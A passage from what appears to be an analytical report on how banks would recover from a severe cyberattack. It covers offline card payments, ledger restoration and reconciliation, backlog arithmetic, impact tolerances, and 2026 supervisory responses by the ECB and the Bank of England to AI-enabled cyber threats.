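| Identification in person | Invented: 200 clerks, each seeing six people an hour for eight hours, serve 9,600 people a day | Open branches, trained staff and trustworthy records to check against |

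In an offline card payment, the terminal checks the card's chip and the customer's PIN by itself, stores the payment and sends it to the bank later. It can't check the balance, so somebody has to accept the loss if the account is empty. If Swedes made 5 million such purchases a day for a week, averaging SEK 300, and 1% went unpaid, the loss would be SEK 105 million, which is small compared with the harm of closing food shops. The Riksbank and the payments industry set a deadline of 1 July 2026 to make offline card payments possible for essential goods.

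Offline payments are a much better fallback for a broken connection than for an attack on credentials. A terminal that can't reach the bank can't check whether the bank has just cancelled a stolen card. The bank would have to either keep allowing offline payments, knowing that thieves could use them, or block them for everyone.

A second payment method may share the first one's point of failure. A customer's debit card, phone payments and bank transfers all draw on the same account, so if her bank freezes it, she loses all three. An account at another bank is a better backup than another card from the same bank, unless both banks depend on the same processor.

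Identifying customers in person is slow even when it works. At the rate in the table, seeing 100,000 locked-out customers, the number of compromised accounts in the earlier loss estimate, would take more than ten days. The consumer group Which? has counted more than 6,000 bank branch closures in Britain since 2015, which means many customers would also have to travel. Clerks could check passports by eye, but this would bring back some of the forgery problems that passport chips solved.

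### Recovery step by step

The bank first isolates the affected systems by cutting connections between its own machines and to other banks and suppliers, so that the intruder can't reach anything else. Those banks and suppliers may disconnect first, and they will want evidence that the bank is safe before they reconnect. After ransomware hit the American broker ICBC Financial Services in November 2023, the firm sent settlement details to other parties on a USB stick carried by a messenger, Bloomberg reported.

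Next, the bank revokes every credential the intruder might have copied, including passwords, access tokens and the keys its programs use to authenticate one another. It must issue replacements from a machine it knows to be clean, or the intruder can steal them too. Staff and software need new credentials before customers do, because customers can't log in until the bank's systems work.

Estonia had to renew digital certificates across a national identity system in 2017, after researchers found a flaw in the chips of roughly 750,000 identity cards. The government suspended the cards' certificates on 3 November and let holders renew them online or at an office. Demand overloaded the renewal service, so the government gave priority to people such as doctors who needed the cards for their work. Estonians could also use a separate mobile identity that did not have the flaw. The state had about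 two months to prepare and there was no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw, two advantages that a bank under attack would not have.

The bank then looks for the latest copy of its ledger that the intruder could not have changed, usually one stored offline or on a system that doesn't allow anyone to alter old records. South Korea's government lost 858 terabytes of civil servants' files in the fire because it had no outside backup of the storage system that held them.

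A bank with a clean copy of its ledger can rebuild by wiping or replacing its machines, reinstalling software from sources it has checked, and loading the ledger. It also has to close the route the intruder used, or the rebuilt system will be as vulnerable as the old one.

Reconciliation brings the old copy of the ledger up to date. The bank adds the payments made since the copy, then checks the results against the central bank's record of changes in its reserves and other banks' records of what they sent and received. A transfer between two customers of the same bank may leave no independent record except the customers' own receipts, so these transfers can be the hardest to confirm.

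Finally, the bank reopens in stages. It might let customers see their balances first, then allow wages and other essential payments, and restore large transfers last. This gives customers a chance to report errors before more money leaves. Opening everything at once would be quicker, but it could lead to a second shutdown, which would damage confidence more than a slower start.

Banks can shorten this work by preparing data in advance. Under Sheltered Harbor, an American industry scheme, banks make protected copies of customers' account data every night. FS-ISAC (2024), the financial industry's group for sharing information about cyber threats, says that banks with such copies can provide essential services within 24 to 36 hours. FS-ISAC helped create the scheme, so an assessor should ask for the results of a full test. A nightly copy also leaves out payments made since it was taken.

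### Why corrupted records are worse than missing ones

Many banks copy each change in their records to a second site within seconds. If a fire destroys a data centre, the bank knows when its records stopped and can continue from the last entry at the other site. This copying does not protect against an intruder who makes false entries, because those are copied too, leaving both ledgers wrong.

If an intruder has been altering balances for 20 days, the last 20 nightly backups all contain false entries. The bank must find out when the changes began before it knows which backup to use. A bank that handles 10 million payments a day would have to add back 200 million after restoring the copy from 21 days ago. Computers can do that quickly, but the difficulty is that people made some of those payments because of false balances.

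Suppose a customer has £1,000 and an intruder changes her balance to £3,000. She spends £1,500 at a shop that uses another bank, and the payment settles. Her bank can correct its ledger, but it can't reverse the settled payment, so her corrected balance is minus £500. Someone must then decide whether she owes the bank that sum or the bank bears the loss. If the intruder had lowered her balance instead, the bank might have refused her rent payment, and correcting the balance later would not undo the missed payment.

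Even a small number of false entries can stop a whole bank from operating. If 5,000 of 5 million accounts are wrong, the bank can't rely on the other 99.9% until it knows which ones are wrong. An undetected intruder could do more lasting harm by changing a few records over several weeks than by deleting every record in one night.

The securities industry thinks banks should not reopen too soon. Protiviti's *Principles for Data Recovery From a Severe Cyber Scenario* argues for rapid but safe recovery, and questions whether a two-hour target is feasible in some scenarios. Two hours is probably too short to find out which ledger entries are false, though it is reasonable for switching to a second site after a power cut.

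### Clearing the backlog

A reopened system has to handle the payments that have been waiting as well as the new ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system normally handles 50 million payments a day and has 20% spare capacity, so it can handle 60 million at most. After a three-day shutdown, 150 million payments are waiting. The spare capacity is 10 million a day, so

*time to clear the backlog = 150 million ÷ 10 million a day = 15 days*

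The time needed to clear the backlog is the length of the shutdown divided by spare capacity as a share of normal volume. With 20% spare capacity, the backlog from a one-day shutdown would take five days to clear. With 10%, the backlog from a three-day shutdown would take 30 days.

Nobody has to wait 15 days if the system processes payments in the order they arrive. A payment that arrives just as the system reopens has 150 million ahead of it, which take two and a half days to clear at 60 million a day, and later payments wait less. But if the operator handles each day's new payments first, only 10 million old ones clear each day and some people wait more than two weeks. It would be better to put urgent payments first. If 15 million of the waiting payments are wages and benefits, the system could clear them in six hours by processing nothing else.

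The estimate could be too high because some people will have paid in cash or given up, or too low if customers send the same payment twice to be sure. Payments that staff have to check may take longest. If 0.1% of the 150 million payments are in dispute and each takes 15 minutes to check, 500 staff working eight hours a day would need more than nine days.

### Impact tolerances

An impact tolerance is the longest disruption to an important service that a firm or its supervisor considers tolerable. Since the end of March 2025, regulators have required large British banks to be able to stay within their tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has its own tolerance for payments, under which firms should be able to complete them by the end of the day they are due. The three-day shutdown in the example would exceed that tolerance on the first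 day, and a recovery in 24 to 36 hours would also be too slow to meet it.

The committee accepts that completing payments on time may sometimes be impossible or undesirable, and expects firms to prepare for that. In its 2024 cyber stress test, the Bank of England found that participants had mature recovery capabilities, but most did not fully understand the committee's tolerance or how an outage could lead to financial instability.

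The length of an outage is a crude measure of harm on its own, since four hours does much more damage on a payday than on a quiet Sunday. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE, FCA and PRA joint publication* (2025), British regulators found that the most mature firms also consider the value and volume of the payments affected. MHA's *Bolstering resilience* adds to these factors the kinds of payment and the people who rely on them. An assessor should ask for tolerances expressed in these terms, such as how many benefit payments can be late and by how many hours.

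### What supervisors asked for in 2026

On 7 July 2026, the ECB wrote to the 110 banks it supervises directly, according to Euronews' *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats* (2026). The letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), gave them until 31 October to submit action plans. Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's supervisory board, wrote that new AI models greatly increase the speed and scale of existing risks rather than creating entirely new ones.

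Buch asked banks to have regularly tested backup, restoration and recovery arrangements, and told them to assume that intruders will get through their outer defences. She suggested exercises in which an attack moves very fast, destroys data or disrupts a cloud provider. But she placed recovery among the longer-term structural measures, and her short-term priorities were protecting exposed systems, installing fixes faster, monitoring, and checking suppliers. Recovering a ledger depends heavily on preparation, so I would have put clean, separate copies of the ledger on the short-term list.

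To free up staff, the ECB postponed the deadline for its annual technology questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027. InfoCom's *Η ΕΚΤ καλεί τις τράπεζες να ενισχύσουν την κυβερνοανθεκτικότητά τους* (2026) reports that the ECB planned no penalties for non-compliance, though it can use the plans to compare banks and intervene where it finds gaps. InfoCom contrasts this with the position of Andrew Bailey of the Bank of England, who called the warning reasonable but preferred a less prescriptive approach.

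Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities. In August, he wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors, asking governments to support the safe release of AI models as a priority (FSB, 2026). He also asked financial firms to prepare for simultaneous disruption at several institutions and to be able to restore critical systems and data from "bare metal", according to ABA Banking Journal's *FSB chair urges financial institutions, tech providers to prepare for AI risks* (2026).

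"Bare metal" has two meanings. Literally, it means rebuilding on machines with nothing installed. Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns banks to prepare for AI-enabled cyber breaches* (2026), a Reuters report, uses it for a system entirely independent of a bank's main technology that can take over if that technology is compromised. A rebuild needs clean copies and spare equipment, and may take days or weeks. A standby system could be running much sooner, but the bank has to maintain it constantly. When a bank says it has a bare metal plan, the assessor should ask which kind it means and how long the last test took.

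Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in October that banks need such options for core services across the whole financial system. Her greatest worry is waking up to find that an attack has paralysed a major bank or core infrastructure. Liz Oakes, a member of the Financial Policy Committee, cites the National Cyber Security Centre's count of more than 200 nationally significant cyber incidents in 2025, up from 89 in 2024.

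### Objections on cost and access

The main objection to an independent recovery system is its cost. Khaleej Times reports that such systems are expensive to build and maintain, though its sources are people familiar with supervisors' thinking rather than the banks. In LCH's *Cyber Threats and Data Recovery Challenges for FMIs*, an industry working group rejected recovery on a "non-similar system", one built differently from the original, for market infrastructures because of its high cost and operational risk. The group preferred storing critical data outside the institution's premises.

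The objection about operational risk has some merit, because staff know a rarely used system less well and every change to the main system requires a matching change to the standby. But a standby that runs the same software as the original may have the same flaw, so an AI that broke into one could break into both. Separate data storage is cheaper and would provide a clean ledger, but there would still be no safe system to run it on.

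A bank's own calculation will also understate the benefit. Suppose that an independent system costs £50 million a year, and that there is a 1% yearly chance of an attack costing the bank £1 billion and everyone else £9 billion. If the system cuts both losses by 80%, the expected savings are

*for the bank: 0.01 × 0.8 × £1 billion = £8 million a year*

*for everyone else: 0.01 × 0.8 × £9 billion = £72 million a year*

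The standby system is worth building for society, but the bank would lose £42 million a year by paying for it. On figures like these, banks will not build enough standby systems if supervisors only encourage them to, so supervisors would have to require the systems or get banks to share the cost. A smaller system that handles only wages, benefits and other essential payments would be a sensible compromise.

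British authorities have so far avoided new requirements. The FCA (2026) said its May joint statement with the Bank of England and the Treasury was not intended to introduce new expectations. In July, the Bank asked firms and authorities to revisit their "deep cyber recovery capabilities", according to MLex's *Don't ignore frontier AI's financial stability risks, UK central bank warns* (2026). Khaleej Times reports that the authorities want to work with the industry on recovery rather than impose rules.

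European banks complained instead that they had to prepare for models they could not use. In July, restrictions on the most capable cyber models excluded eurozone banks, according to Cyprus Mail's *ECB gives eurozone banks four months to counter AI cyber threats* (2026). Khaleej Times describes frustration among European banks and regulators, and concern that American banks would test new models first. The complaint is fair when it comes to finding software flaws, but it is a poor excuse for weak recovery plans, because a bank can practise restoring its ledger without an AI model.

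The first results since the October deadline are not encouraging, although they don't come from the action plans. *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reports that the ECB's latest annual review of banks found cyber and technology deficiencies at 92% of lenders, and that almost three-quarters received poor scores. A deficiency can be minor, so the 92% does not mean that nearly every bank would fail to recover. Buch wrote in the letter that the ECB would analyse the plans across the sector and share its conclusions with the banks, but did not promise to publish them.

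Britain is relying more on exercises. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that an industry group simulated the disruption of a global cloud provider in October, and that financial authorities planned to practise responding to several simultaneous AI-related incidents in December. The Bank of England will include a frontier AI scenario in its 2027 stress test of cyber and operational resilience. Regulators are consulting until 26 February 2027 on guidance that explains existing rules without adding new ones. UK Finance says the Bank wants its tests to emphasise simultaneous disruption at many firms and less time to respond. Such a test would be most informative if banks had to restore a ledger containing false entries, using only the staff and suppliers still available when every other bank needed the same help.
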